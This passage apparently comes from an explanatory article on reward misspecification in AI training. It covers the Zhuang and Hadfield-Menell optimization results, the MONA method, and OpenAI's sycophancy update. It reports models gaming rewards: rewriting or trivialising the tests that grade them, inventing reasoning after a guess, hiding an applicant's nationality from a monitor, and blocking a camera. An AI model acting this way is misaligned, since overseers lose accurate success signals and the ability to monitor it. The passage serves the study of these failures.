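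The benchmarks are only a stand-in for quality, since a language model grades the counseling benchmark and nobody tested whether patients did better. In the main results, the grader was the same model that proposed the penalties, so it might have given higher scores to answers without the habits it had flagged. But when the researchers used a different grader, Kimi K3, the gap at the end of training was slightly wider (3.54 against 4.06). A more basic limit is that the method can penalize only habits that already appear in the answers.

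### What happens to qualities the reward leaves out

All of these methods depend on someone having thought of the qualities to reward or penalize. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically what happens to the others. Their model has these assumptions:

- A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point, raising one means lowering another.
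- The reward covers only some of the attributes and never changes.
- The AI system keeps raising the reward until it can raise it no further.

The paper proves two results. First, if the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value. Second, if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and a missing attribute can fall far enough, the person's well-being eventually drops below any given level. This holds however the system optimizes.

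An invented example with two attributes shows the pattern. Suppose a chatbot's answers have an accuracy and an approval, the developer values their sum, and limited resources keep accuracy² + approval² at or below 100. The developer rewards only approval:

| Approval | Accuracy | Value to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 8 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14.0 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
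| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the change helps slightly, so a developer who checked early would judge it an improvement. After that, each gain in approval lowers accuracy by more than the gain is worth, until accuracy reaches zero.

The loss stops at 10 only because accuracy can't go below zero here. If accuracy had no floor and the constraint were e^accuracy + e^approval ≤ 2, approval could rise from 0 to at most about 0.69, and pushing it toward that value would lower accuracy without bound.

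Adding accuracy to the reward fixes this example, since the system would stop at 7.1 on both. But if the reward omits a third attribute the developer cares about, such as whether users make better decisions a month later, that attribute falls to its minimum instead. The hospital payments had a similar gap when the score counted pain control but included no measure of addiction.

The proof applies to optimization that continues forever, but real training stops. Developers also usually penalize a model for moving far from its starting version. A model in training may not yet have reached the limit of its resources, so accuracy and approval can improve together for a while. The result is a good reason to expect problems from long training on an incomplete reward, but it gives no estimate of how soon they will start.

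Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to require the system to leave the attributes missing from the reward unchanged, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. The other is to update the reward regularly so that it covers whatever the person currently values most relative to the resources it requires. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Dynalize applies roughly the same idea, with a language model in the person's role.

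A reward can also cause trouble by including something that is only a means to an end. In the simple example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward for reaching a goal, but then has to wait a long time before it can do so again. A stepping stone on the way gives a twentieth of that reward, and the agent can stay there and collect it at every step. If the goal gives 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, going for the goal earns about 0.1 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. A small reward can therefore outweigh a large one when a system can collect it repeatedly, and this matters more for AI agents that take many steps than for chatbots that give one answer.

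### Which signal should check the other

Outcome rewards have an obvious advantage as the primary reward. A test of a computer program gives the same result whether the accompanying explanation is flattering or rude, while a reward model can learn to prefer flattery from the people who rated its training examples. OpenAI's April 2025 update, in which user ratings apparently weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check, supports giving outcomes priority. So does Dynalize's finding that a retrained reward model was just as easy to exploit. On this view, a developer should use approval to choose among answers that have already passed a check, as the conditional length reward does.

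But models exploit outcome rewards too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that checkers usually score only the final answer, not the steps that led to it. A model that guesses correctly and makes up its reasoning afterwards gets the same reward as one that solved the problem. An agent with access to files and tools can also, for example, rewrite the tests that grade its work. Hospitals that report their own infections have a similar opportunity to alter the data used to grade them.

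Google DeepMind researchers have proposed the opposite order, with human approval as the check on outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with plans of several steps, in which an early step makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it trains each action on the reward it brings now plus all the rewards that follow. Their method drops the later rewards and replaces them with a judgment:

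Reward for an action = immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The overseer must make the estimate without seeing the action's results. Otherwise, a plan that games the final result would earn approval because it worked. The researchers found that gaming can return when approval depends on outcomes.

Their main experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. An invented version shows the incentive. Valid tests earn 1 point, whether thorough or trivial. The code then earns the share of those tests that it passes:

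| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Code's pass rate | Total, ordinary training | Overseer's estimate | Reward for tests under MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favors trivial tests because they are easy to pass in the next step. Under MONA, the later pass rate doesn't affect which tests the model learns to write, and the overseer prefers thorough ones.

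The actual experiment followed this pattern in ten repeated runs. Ordinary training produced a high measured reward, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests that the model had never seen. MONA lowered the measured reward, and the code did much better on those tests. Farquhar and colleagues report the same contrast in two other artificial settings. In one, a model reviewing loan applications learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes from a monitor that was looking for it there. In the other, a simple program moving blocks on a grid learned to block a camera to score twice.

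Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because flattering a user takes only one step and the overseer may be the one who enjoys it. It also keeps a model from learning good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer judging in advance would have marked it down. The researchers therefore don't recommend training today's systems with MONA. They think the risk from strange strategies is still limited, and intend the method for future systems that could outwit their overseers.

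The two positions are largely compatible because they address different weaknesses. Approval is weakest when a single answer can please the person judging it, and a checked result is more reliable in those cases. If the system can influence how its work is measured, which is where outcome rewards are weakest, it helps to have a person judge the plan before anyone sees the result. Neither signal is much use if the system can manipulate it.

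The MONA researchers measured success by outcomes, comparing the two kinds of training using separate tests that the model could not change. MONA's formula also includes both an immediate reward and the overseer's estimate, so a developer can have people approve the tests a model writes and still use hidden tests to score the code.
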